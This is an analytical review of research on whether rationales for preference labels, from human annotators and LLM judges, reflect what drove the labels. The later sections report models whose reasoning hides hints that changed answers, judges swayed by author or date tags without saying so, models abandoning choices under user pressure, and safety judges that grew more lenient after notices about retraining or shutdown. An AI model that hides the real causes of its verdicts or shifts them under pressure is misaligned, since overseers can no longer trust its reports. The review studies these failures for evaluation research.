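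With colour photographs, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of the rest. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for them. With black-and-white faces, much like those in the original study, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned.

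Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments to estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the unreported swaps, though the rate differed greatly between photographs and faces. The estimate may also be too high, because someone who remembers their original choice can work out that a swap occurred once they know to look for one. The researchers acknowledge this problem, but they are right that failing to report a swap is poor evidence of failing to notice it.

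Grassi and colleagues' criteria would also change Wu's undetected share of 91%. They counted an explanation that clearly referred to the original picture as a sign that the participant had noticed the manipulation. If all 69 of Wu's justifications traceable to the original response met that standard, the undetected share would fall to 56.5%. Nine of the people who never objected also described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

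Wu argues that covert detection makes no difference to developers, since an annotator who notices a problem and says nothing leaves the same bad data as one who never notices. But the difference matters for fixing rationales, because an annotator who knowingly invents a reason might stop if the page invited objections, while one who is confabulating has noticed nothing to object to.

Inviting people to object does not seem to be enough by itself to make them catch a swapped choice. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) gave participants a button for saying that they had chosen the other face, and in the first experiment they still caught only about one swap in five. Trust in the researchers was part of the reason. When a fake computer error interrupted the session and an actor posing as a researcher fumbled the repair,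 participants caught 44% of the next swaps, against 11% when the actor seemed competent. In an online version with 442 people, a welcome message that made the researchers seem inexperienced had a smaller effect, which had faded by the second swap. Annotators who assume that their software works may miss swapped labels for the same reason.

Other laboratories have replicated the basic effect, though detection rates vary. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. Hall and colleagues swapped jams and teas in a supermarket, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. But Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85%. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach,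 2018) found that warning eyewitnesses about possible errors made them detect swaps faster but no more often. However, Marchant and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which an intensive interview about the decision raised detection from 33% to 80%.

Some participants who say nothing have therefore noticed the swap, perhaps most of them when the options are easy to remember, but probably not all. Johansson reports that many participants were astonished when they learned of the trick, and some did not believe it. In one of his computer experiments, people rated the substituted face for attractiveness. When they had not noticed the swap, only 33% later remembered their original choice, compared with 92% for ordinary trials. In two versions without the rating, most people did remember their original choice.

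### From swapped choices to ordinary ones

A swap shows that people can write a convincing reason for a choice they did not make, but not that their reasons for real choices are false. Someone asked to justify a response may just look at it and describe what is good about it. The reason they give is false after a swap, but without a swap it will often be true, because people frequently choose a response for its good features. If Wu had not swapped the "morning star" pair, the same participant might have praised the explanation about Venus, and that might have been their real reason for choosing it.

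The 2006 comparison is the bridge between the two cases. If explanations of real choices came from genuine self-knowledge and explanations of swapped ones did not, one might expect them to read differently. Suppose that a share $f$ of the explanations for real choices are faithful and that the rest resemble the explanations for swapped choices, which are all confabulated. On any measure, such as the proportion of nouns, the average difference between the two sets is then

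$$\text{real} - \text{swapped} = f \times (\text{faithful} - \text{confabulated})$$

The difference could be close to zero because few explanations are faithful or because faithful and confabulated explanations look alike, and the comparison doesn't show which. The second possibility is plausible because even deliberate lies are hard to detect from wording. Hall and colleagues note that untrained people detect them no better than chance and that software is right only 60% to 65% of the time.

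This comparison therefore supports the claim that a reader cannot recognize a faithful explanation by how detailed or confident it is, but it is almost no help in estimating how many explanations are false. Hall and colleagues were similarly careful when they replied to the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard, who had warned against generalizing from trivial choices. They wrote that their method was neutral on whether ordinary explanations are confabulated, and called this a harder hypothesis that still needed testing.

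Even the better-supported conclusion comes from Swedish speakers talking about faces. For written rationales about AI responses, Wu reports only that justifications for undetected swaps matched genuine ones in length and timing. In annotators' favour, people in about a third of the swapped trials described the response they had really chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. They remembered something of it, though this doesn't prove that the features they mentioned had decided their choice.

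### Telling a language model that it chose the other response

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models from eight companies, using 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and explained why. Wu then calmly thanked it for preferring the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the error 99 times out of 100. The other time, it called a response "focused, clear, and relevant" right after calling the same response "unhelpful and repetitive".

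The models could find the error by rereading their own explanations, which were still in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated the test, keeping only the choice from the first step. Acceptance rose significantly in four models and fell in one. The largest change was in DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected nearly every error.

Wu concludes that some models detect the error by shallow text matching rather than "genuine self-monitoring". It is unclear what else they could have used, because these models have no memory of a choice outside the conversation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Its later answers were spread across all ten, since it had never settled on one. When the researchers wrote a secret choice into the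 text, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. A model asked to explain an earlier verdict can therefore reread the record or judge the pair again, but it can't consult a private memory of why it decided. More worryingly, Wu found that DeepSeek-R1 went along with the user about half the time when the user contradicted its choice, even though the bare choice was still in the conversation.

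Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that a model tends to stick with an earlier answer it can see, but not when they attributed that answer to another model. Telling a judge that it preferred a response may therefore make it more likely to defend that response, although Wu did not test this separately.

Open pressure got models to accept the other response far more often than a false attribution did. Wu correctly stated the model's choice, then said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate across the thirteen models with valid data was 91.4%. These models abandoned their choice when a user disagreed, even though they had not lost track of it.

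LLM judges ordinarily write a verdict and a critique without anyone challenging them, so these percentages are not error rates for stored rationales. They matter when a developer later asks a judge about an old label. If Responses 1 and 2 were swapped in the record, some judges will explain the wrong verdict without pointing out the mistake. If the developer hints at the expected answer, most of the models in this test would probably give it. All fifteen models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

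### What flipped labels do to a reward model

In the third experiment, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models on the data. The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scored the chosen response above the rejected one on untouched test pairs. DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, lost half its margin when 16.3% of the training labels were swapped, while Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion, lost half at 32.6%.

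Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, hardly moved. For DeBERTa it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%. The reason is that accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, however narrow the lead. If a response would win with probability $p$ under clean labels, and a share $s$ of labels is flipped at random, its new probability of winning is

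$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. If a response wins 80% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model that fits the labels perfectly gives it a margin of 1.39. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers the winning probability to 68% and the margin to 0.75, but the model still ranks the pair correctly. Real models lose some accuracy because small errors in their scores can reverse the ranking when the margin is small.

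Wu also tested whether flipped labels led reward models to pick worse responses. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected its favourite, and the model trained on clean labels graded the selections. Selecting with the clean model raised the grade by 0.335, while selecting with a model trained on 50% flipped labels did no better than picking at random. Every reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the responses were improving. The grading favours the clean model, though, because it graded its own selections.

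The damage also depended on which labels were flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest left it largely intact. Wu connects this to choice blindness by arguing that people and models are most easily misled about close calls. The evidence for models is indirect, because Wu counted a model's preference as weak whenever it disagreed with the human label. For people, Grassi and colleagues found that participants reported fewer swaps when they were less confident in their choice.

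The larger gap is between failing to notice a swap and giving a wrong label. Wu's annotators had already made their choices when the justification page appeared, and an ordinary platform would have stored those choices correctly. The 91% is therefore not a rate of label corruption and can't be compared with the 16.3% or 32.6% that halved the margin. The third experiment shows what wrong labels would do, whatever their cause.

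Random label errors can also strengthen a reward model's preference for long answers, and anyone who reads annotators' rationales to explain that preference would miss this cause. In a DeBERTa reward model, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped at random. With half flipped, the labels contained no information about quality, yet the model still tended to rank longer responses higher.

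## Do annotators' written explanations match what predicts their labels?

Researchers can study a finished dataset without deceiving annotators. With thousands of labels, they can identify features that preferred responses tend to have, then check whether annotators mentioned those features. Psychologists have similarly compared how much weight people said they gave each factor with the weights fitted to their choices. The largest comparison of this kind for preference data found that most explanations describe a real difference between the responses. That is mildly encouraging, but a reason invented after choosing would usually describe a real difference too.

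### The explanations and the rules for writing them

HelpSteer2-Preference has the longest explanations. Wang and colleagues published 24,698 of them, averaging about 100 words, after giving annotators very little guidance on what to write. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked for one or two sentences, and the average length fell from 483 characters to 215.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,603 annotators in five countries, who picked the best of four responses at each turn of a conversation. The annotators made 233,319 choices and explained 44% of them. Comments in PRISM, an earlier dataset about contentious topics, are hard to tie to particular choices because people generally commented only at the end of a conversation.

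The instructions affect what kind of reason an annotator can give. HelpSteer3's annotators had to open with a set phrase, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", and avoid vague or first-person statements like "I think that". These rules keep the records consistent, but they also rule out the most natural ways of admitting to a hunch. An annotator who follows them may justify a label without ever reporting what caused it. Community Alignment's annotators wrote more personally. One chose a cycling itinerary because "the list format helps me better read and understand" it.

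Wang and colleagues left explanations that did not name a better response, about 7.6% of the total, out of the published HelpSteer2 data because they wanted every justification in the same format. Some of these explanations candidly called the two responses equal, although the form had no option for a tie. The discarded explanations would have been useful to a developer looking for labels that were nearly arbitrary.

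An annotator might also get a chatbot to write the explanation. HelpSteer3's annotators could search the web but were not allowed to use language models. Some may have broken this rule, and violations would be hard to detect. A chatbot given both responses and the annotator's choice can easily find a real difference between them and present it as the reason. That explanation would not be evidence of why the annotator made the choice, even though the difference it describes is real.

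### What annotators mention

HelpSteer's annotators also scored each response on five attributes. To find out which of these the explanations mentioned, Wang and colleagues listed words associated with each attribute, such as "accurate" for correctness and "simple" for complexity, and counted the explanations containing them. In 2024 they also asked a language model whether each explanation discussed the attribute. In 2025 they applied the same word lists to both datasets.

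| Attribute | HelpSteer2, word count (2024) | HelpSteer2, language model (2024) | HelpSteer2, word count (2025) | HelpSteer3, word count (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence, including formatting | 3.5% | 30.3% | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% | 17.1% | 9.2% |

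The two word counts for HelpSteer2 are very hard to reconcile. Both cover the same words in the same dataset, but mentions of complexity are 28 times as frequent in the second. The higher figure is easier to believe because the word list includes "easy", "basic" and "simply", which should appear fairly often in 100-word texts. The 0.6% should not be quoted by itself. Still, complexity comes last in every column, so annotators probably did mention it least.

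Wang and colleagues (2024) found that only 0.6% of explanations mentioned complexity, and took this as a sign that complexity barely affected people's judgements. They reasoned similarly about style. Only 5.9% of explanations discussed qualities such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% discussed whether a response agreed with the user or copied the user's way of writing. Earlier research had found that such factors sway judgements considerably, so Wang and colleagues suggested that their guidelines had focused annotators on substance.

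That conclusion assumes that annotators mention what influences them. Friendliness was not among the criteria in their guidelines, and they would leave it out of their explanations whether it had no effect or had one that they missed or knew was against the rules. Response order may be another influence that they left out. In the same dataset, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that whatever annotators read last made a stronger impression. They did not include position among the 29 attributes they looked for in the explanations, but the stocking experiment suggests that few annotators would have mentioned it anyway.

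Mention rates also depend on the instructions. HelpSteer3's programmers had to check whether code contained enough comments, and 38.0% of their explanations use words about length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to that instruction. The word limit also affects mention rates. HelpSteer3's explanations are less than half as long as HelpSteer2's, and every attribute comes up less often.

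Judging whether the explanations are faithful requires knowing how strongly each attribute predicts the label. For HelpSteer2, the difference between two responses' helpfulness scores correlates with the preference at 0.90. This is weak evidence about what causes the preference, because an overall helpfulness score is already close to a preference judgment. But when two responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so something the five-point score did not capture decided those labels.

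HelpSteer3 allows a rough comparison between how often explanations mention length and how much length affects the labels. The reward model trained on its English-language labels was much more likely to favor long-winded wrong answers than the one trained on its multilingual labels. Words about length or detail appear in 31% to 38% of the English-language explanations and 22% of the multilingual ones. This is what one would expect if annotators were reporting a real influence. But the comparison covers only two reward models, and the multilingual explanations are so short that they mention everything less often. The word list also includes "thorough" and "comprehensive", which an annotator may use to praise content rather than length.

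Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, verbosity should not normally have affected the ranking unless the responses tied on everything else, so it is odd that annotators wrote "more detailed" as a reason. They may have meant "more complete", which counted in a response's favor under the guidelines, and a word count cannot distinguish the two.

### Finding the predictors without reading the explanations

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find predictive features without choosing them in advance. They applied it to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

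The first step is to find how the responses in a pair tend to differ. A language model converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one embedding from the other represents the difference between the responses, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few reusable features. Theirs has 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. A feature's value is positive if Response A has more of it and negative if Response B does.

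The second step names the features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model then chooses which response better fits the description in each of 300 other pairs. If its choices do not correlate significantly with the feature's values, Movva and colleagues drop the feature.

Only the third step uses the labels. For each feature $j$, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

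$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta)$$

Here $y = 1$ means that the annotator preferred Response A, $z_j$ is the feature's value, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. The function $\sigma$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and $\alpha$ accounts for a general tendency to choose one side. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of equal length. Movva and colleagues also convert $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret.

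In the Community Alignment dataset, being direct and on topic raised a response's predicted win rate by 36 percentage points, and using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48. A simple model using all the features achieved about 70% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. For HH-RLHF the figure was only 30%, so the features can miss much of what distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones.

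These are correlations, as Movva and colleagues point out, and they can be misleading. For example, mentioning environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-point drop in a response's win rate in Community Alignment. The annotators were probably rejecting off-topic answers, because when the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning.

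An annotator who wrote "Response B did not stick to my question" would then have given the real reason, but the explanation would still not match the predictor. A developer reading it would also not learn that a reward model could come to penalize responses for discussing sustainability, even when a user asks about it. For finding this kind of fault, the regression would be more useful than a perfectly honest explanation.

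### Six explanations in ten

Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment's explanations to check their features. For 5,000 pairs, they asked a language model whether each annotator's explanation mentioned any of the pair's four most active features. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when they substituted four random features that were inactive for the pair.

The second figure shows how easily a match can arise by accident. Many explanations praise practical suggestions or clear organization, and several features are about just that. Suppose that a share $g$ of explanations truly refer to an active feature, and that the rest match by accident as often as they do with inactive features. Then

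$$0.604 = g + (1 - g) \times 0.333, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g \approx 0.41$$

On that assumption, about four in ten explanations cite a difference that the autoencoder also found. The gap between 60.4% and 33.3% is far too large to be due to chance, and its size surprised Movva and colleagues, given Nisbett and Wilson's findings.

However, the test compares explanations with *active* features, which are identified without using the labels. A feature is active if the two responses differ on it, even if annotators do not care about it. A match therefore shows that the annotator described a real difference between the responses, but not that this difference predicted the label, let alone caused it.

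Confabulated explanations would often match too. Suppose an annotator chose the longer response because it looked impressive, then glanced back at it and praised its bulleted list. If the other response had no list, the explanation would match. Explanations in Wu's choice blindness experiment that praised a list found only in the response the participant had rejected might also match. The 60.4% figure does count against the idea that annotators mostly write stock phrases without looking at the responses.

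A mismatch is not a sign of dishonesty either. Many explanations are brief. They also cover a choice among four responses, while the features describe only two, so an annotator may be explaining why the winner beat a response outside the pair. The feature descriptions are also imprecise, and across the seven datasets, the correlation between a feature's values and a language model's reading of its description averaged only 0.33.

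In one published non-match, an annotator preferred a plot outline because it was "the most structured". The outline gave each part of the story a length in minutes, so the most active feature for the pair was about time management, and the language model recorded no match. But structure is a highly plausible reason for preferring an outline, and structured formatting is among the strongest predictors in the dataset. In another non-match, the annotator praised a response for making it clear that the design program Sketch is for iOS, although the response had said macOS. The annotator may still have preferred it for its clarity.

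A more demanding test would check whether annotators mention a feature more often when it predicts their choices more strongly. It would have to analyze each annotator separately, because averages hide differences between people. For example, most of Community Alignment's annotators disliked paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred them to lists. If one of that 18% wrote "I liked that it read like normal prose", the explanation could be true even though it contradicts the dataset's strongest trend.

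Annotators' general priorities could be tested in the same way, as Morris and colleagues did with people choosing homes and films. But the median annotator in Community Alignment made only 67 choices, while the home-renters made 100, and on average a given feature differs between the two responses in only about one pair in eight. Movva and colleagues consider this too little data to estimate many features at once for each person. PRISM has even less data per person, with a median of 19 choices.

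Stated priorities can also be too vague to compare with features. In PRISM, a neutral and formal tone raised a response's win rate by 9 points, while declining to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. Someone who said they valued neutrality could have meant either the tone or the lack of a personal opinion.

### LMArena users and refusals

The same method revealed a serious problem in data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Movva and colleagues found that refusing the user's request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 points, the largest effect they found in this dataset. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, they saw chatbots correctly refuse toxic requests and lose to chatbots that complied.

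A reward model trained on the original data got 8.9% of the safety questions right on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature and trained again. The safety score rose to 46.2%, while performance on the rest of the test did not change significantly.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it is about the reward model, not the users. It shows that those 1,000 labels were making the reward model unsafe. It doesn't show that each user objected to the refusal, although that is hard to doubt in this case. The original labels correctly recorded which response the users preferred, but the researchers changed them because they did not want a model to learn that preference.

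Even honest explanations might not have been enough to reveal the same problem. A user who wrote "the other one wouldn't answer" would have been giving the real reason, but many refusals are unnecessary, so a developer who read a few such comments could easily have agreed with them. Only the whole dataset, examined alongside the users' requests, showed how often the complaint came from people whose requests deserved refusal.

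### Scores that agree with their own verdict

In some datasets, annotators give scores on several criteria instead of, or as well as, a written reason. Scores are easier to check against a verdict because nobody has to interpret them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly of LLM judges, makes this check using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also say which they prefer overall.

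Pan and colleagues applied a cautious rule to the scores. A response wins if it is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each response is ahead on something, or they tie on everything, there is no winner. They compared the rule's winner with the rater's overall preference, using first the rater's own scores and then the average scores of the other three people. They also tried the scores of just one other person.

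| Source of the criterion scores | Disagreements in 2,707 choices | Disagreements in 2,175 choices |
|---|---|---|
| The rater | 16 (0.6%) | 12 (0.6%) |
| Average of the other three raters | 780 (28.8%) | 590 (27.1%) |
| One other rater | – | 651 (29.9%) |

Each column covers only choices where the rater had an overall preference and every source in that column produced a winner. The result for a single peer rules out averaging as the cause of the gap. Pan and colleagues also found close agreement in HUMAINE, a dataset with four criteria, where people's own scores contradicted their overall choice in 0.9% of 22,437 cases.

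One explanation is that a rater first scores the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then prefers the one with the better scores. Other people's scores predict the verdict less well because those people judged the criteria differently. If so, the scores accurately record the rater's reasons, and a developer can rely on them.

The other explanation is that the verdict influences the scores. A rater likes one response, perhaps for its length or tone, and then marks it as more helpful and more truthful because it seems better in general. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Other people's scores would again predict the verdict less well, because those people formed different impressions. On this account, the rater's own scores agree with the verdict almost perfectly because they came from it.

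The 0.6% fits both explanations equally well. It does not show that annotators can beat an outsider's guesses, which is Nisbett and Wilson's test, because the other raters in MultiPref were giving their own opinions of the responses, not guessing anyone's choice. And someone who knows their own verdict can always produce scores to match it, with or without insight into how they reached it.

The rule also skips cases where each response is better on a different criterion. These cases would tell a developer the most, because the rater's choice shows which criterion matters more to them. They were rare, since the rater's own scores produced a winner under the rule in 3,269 (93%) of the 3,515 choices with a clear overall preference. Perhaps one response usually really is at least as good on all three criteria. A halo effect would produce the same pattern, since raters who like a response overall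 would seldom mark it down on anything.

HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response before stating a preference, but they could have formed an overall impression before scoring, and that impression could have influenced the scores. HelpSteer3's guidelines require the scores to agree with the preference. A response rated "much better" must lead by at least two points on helpfulness, and one rated "slightly better" by no more than one. A close fit between HelpSteer3's scores and preferences may therefore show only that annotators followed the guidelines.

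An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing something that should affect only one criterion, or none. For example, a researcher could make the less accurate response friendlier without altering its facts. If raters then preferred it more often but scored its truthfulness as before, they would be judging truthfulness separately from preference. If they also rated it more truthful, their liking for the response would have influenced their truthfulness scores.

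## Do LLM judges mention the cues that change their verdicts?

LLM judges usually don't mention the cues that change their verdicts, although how often they do depends on the judge, the task and where researchers look for a mention. Researchers test this by changing one cue in a pair, seeing whether the verdict changes, and checking whether the judge's rationale mentions the cue. The test is harder to run on human annotators because they remember a pair after judging it, while an LLM judge starts afresh each time.

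### History: hints planted in test questions

The method comes from research on how language models answer questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that in 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The features changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning did not mention them.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried this on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out.

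These percentages depend heavily on how the hints are worded and how the reasoning is graded. Young used more explicit hints and measured an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Across 10,276 changed answers from 12 open-weight models, one grader found acknowledgments in 69.7%, while another method found them in 82.6%. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when it was a false claim that they had chosen the same answer before.

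Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers, using a rougher keyword search. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress mention of the hint, but the prompt asked them to select an answer, not to explain it, so a short reply may omit the hint simply because it gives no explanation. Either way, a developer who stores only a judge's final text may be discarding the part that mentions the cue.

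### Hints in 2026 models

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each model received a question with no agreed answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. This is stricter than checking whether the reasoning mentions the user's leanings, because a model can mention that the user is conservative and then argue the conservative side as if on the merits.

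All 15 models stated the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's leanings from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated them. Gema and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to detect tailored answers. It scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer added at most 0.02.

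These models were answering questions, not judging responses, but the result about raw evidence matters for preference labels. A tag that reads "written in 2025" is an explicit cue. The prompt doesn't state a response's length, tone or layout, so a judge may be even less likely to report their influence.

*hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a LessWrong post that covers closed models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, reports that models are more faithful about incorrect hints than correct ones, although for the newest models the test could use only summaries of their reasoning. This may be because a model given a correct hint can usually find a good argument for the answer and cite that instead of the hint. If so, judges comparing two decent responses are in a similar position, because each response has real merits to cite.

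### Swapping tags between two responses

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of judges. It used 100 pairs of responses from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers to factual questions, and 100 from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Six models judged each pair. The prompt included a made-up statement about each response after the two responses, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)." The researchers then swapped the statements and asked again, leaving the responses as they were.

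They tested six families of tags. One gave the source as a human, an expert, a language model or unknown, and another gave the date as 1950 or 2025. The other four described the author as old or young, male or female, Black or white, and educated or uneducated.

The verdict shift rate measures how far the verdicts move when the tags change places, but Marioriyad and colleagues define it in two ways. Their methods section describes it as the share of pairs whose verdict changes. The captions of their results tables describe it as a difference in how often the judge picks Response 1:

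$$\text{shift} = P(\text{picks 1} \mid \text{1 new, 2 old}) - P(\text{picks 1} \mid \text{1 old, 2 new})$$

The definitions agree only if every changed verdict moves in the same direction. Suppose that in 35 of 100 pairs a judge picks whichever response has the 2025 tag, and in 5 pairs it picks whichever has the 1950 tag. The verdict changes in 40% of pairs, but the difference is 35 − 5, or 30 percentage points. The published results must be differences, because some are negative and a share of pairs can't be. They are therefore minimum estimates of how many verdicts changed.

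The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly refer to the tag, for example by saying that the newer response has more current information. Marioriyad and colleagues average it over both arrangements of the tags. The results for the date tags, for five of the judges, were:

| Judge | Factual answers: shift (points) | Factual answers: acknowledged | Creative writing: shift (points) | Creative writing: acknowledged |
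|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

All five judges favoured the response dated 2025. The sixth, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on creative writing, at 71 points, and never mentioned the date on either dataset.

Gemma and Qwen often acknowledged the cue and still followed it. On creative writing they almost never acknowledged it, although their verdicts shifted nearly as much. Facts go out of date, so "more current" is a reasonable justification for preferring a factual answer, but it is hard to defend as a reason for preferring a story. If that explains the drop, judges mention a cue when it would make a good argument, which is how Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves.

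### Tags with effects and tags without

The judges rarely mentioned the other tags that influenced them. They preferred responses labelled as human to those labelled as written by a language model, and ranked responses of unknown origin last, but no judge mentioned the source in more than 2% of its rationales. An "expert" label influenced GPT-4o more than a "human" label did. When the other response was of unknown origin, the two labels shifted its verdicts by 18 and 7 points respectively. Judges also favoured older authors but seldom mentioned age.

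Education had the largest single effect. On creative writing, Qwen's verdicts shifted by 74 points towards the "educated" author, and 13% of its rationales mentioned education. On factual answers, 76% of its rationales did.

Gender tags shifted verdicts by no more than 6 points, in no consistent direction, and no rationale mentioned them. The omission may be honest, because a judge has no reason to mention a tag that had no effect. But the tables can't rule out that the tags changed verdicts in both directions and the changes cancelled out.

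Ethnicity tags also had little overall effect, but Qwen mentioned them in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, where its shift was −3 points. A developer who searched these rationales for signs of bias would find many references to race, very few to source, and none to gender or age. The developer would therefore notice a tag that made little difference to the verdicts and see almost no sign of two that mattered more.

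Averaged over all judges and tags, the shift was about 18 points on factual answers and 23 on creative writing, while the acknowledgment rate was 10% on factual answers and 2% on creative writing. The rationales were therefore less informative on creative writing, an open-ended task of the kind where preference labels matter most and developers most need informative rationales.

*The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment that used only GPT-4o and a Gemini model, with source and date tags. The acknowledgment rate was zero in every condition.

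### What the prompt asked for

Marioriyad and colleagues' prompt makes these low rates less surprising. It told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, choose a response, and briefly explain "why this response is better", which asks the judge to justify its verdict rather than report what caused it. A 2025 tag does not make a story better, so a judge that followed the instructions would not mention the tag even if it could tell that the tag had mattered. The researchers did not try asking the judge what had influenced its verdict.

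The judge also had to give its verdict before its reason, so the reason could not have affected the verdict. The judge had to base the reason on the responses, the tags and its own choice. HelpSteer's annotators also gave their reasons afterwards, whereas generative reward models give theirs first. Tapwal and colleagues tested a method in which the judge must record its evidence before scoring.

All six judges are also several generations old. The study is good evidence that rationales can omit a strong influence on the verdict, but its percentages may not hold for the judges of late 2026.

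### Telling judges what their verdicts would lead to

Another experiment used a judge that reasons before its verdict. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026, listed in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML) had three judges rate 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every response four times, once with a neutral prompt and three times with a notice about the consequences of the scores. One notice said low-scoring models would be retrained, another said they would be shut down, and the third said high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of people.

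Gupta and colleagues expected the first two notices to make judges more lenient and the deployment notice to make them stricter. They report that all three made judges slightly more lenient on average. The largest drop in unsafe verdicts they highlight came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rating subtly harmful responses from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It called 33.1% of them unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% with the deployment notice. The researchers searched 4,560 of this judge's reasoning texts for words such as "retrain", "decommission" and "consequence", and found no acknowledgment of the notices.

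The effect is weaker than the 9.8-point drop suggests. On similar responses from a second benchmark, WildGuard, the same notice instead made the same judge 2.4 points stricter. The paper reports average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two benchmarks, but averaging its detailed results gives only 0.3 to 2.6. The experiment also had no control condition with an irrelevant notice of the same length. Notices with opposite implications moved verdicts in the same direction on average, so the judges may have been reacting to any extra text headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT".

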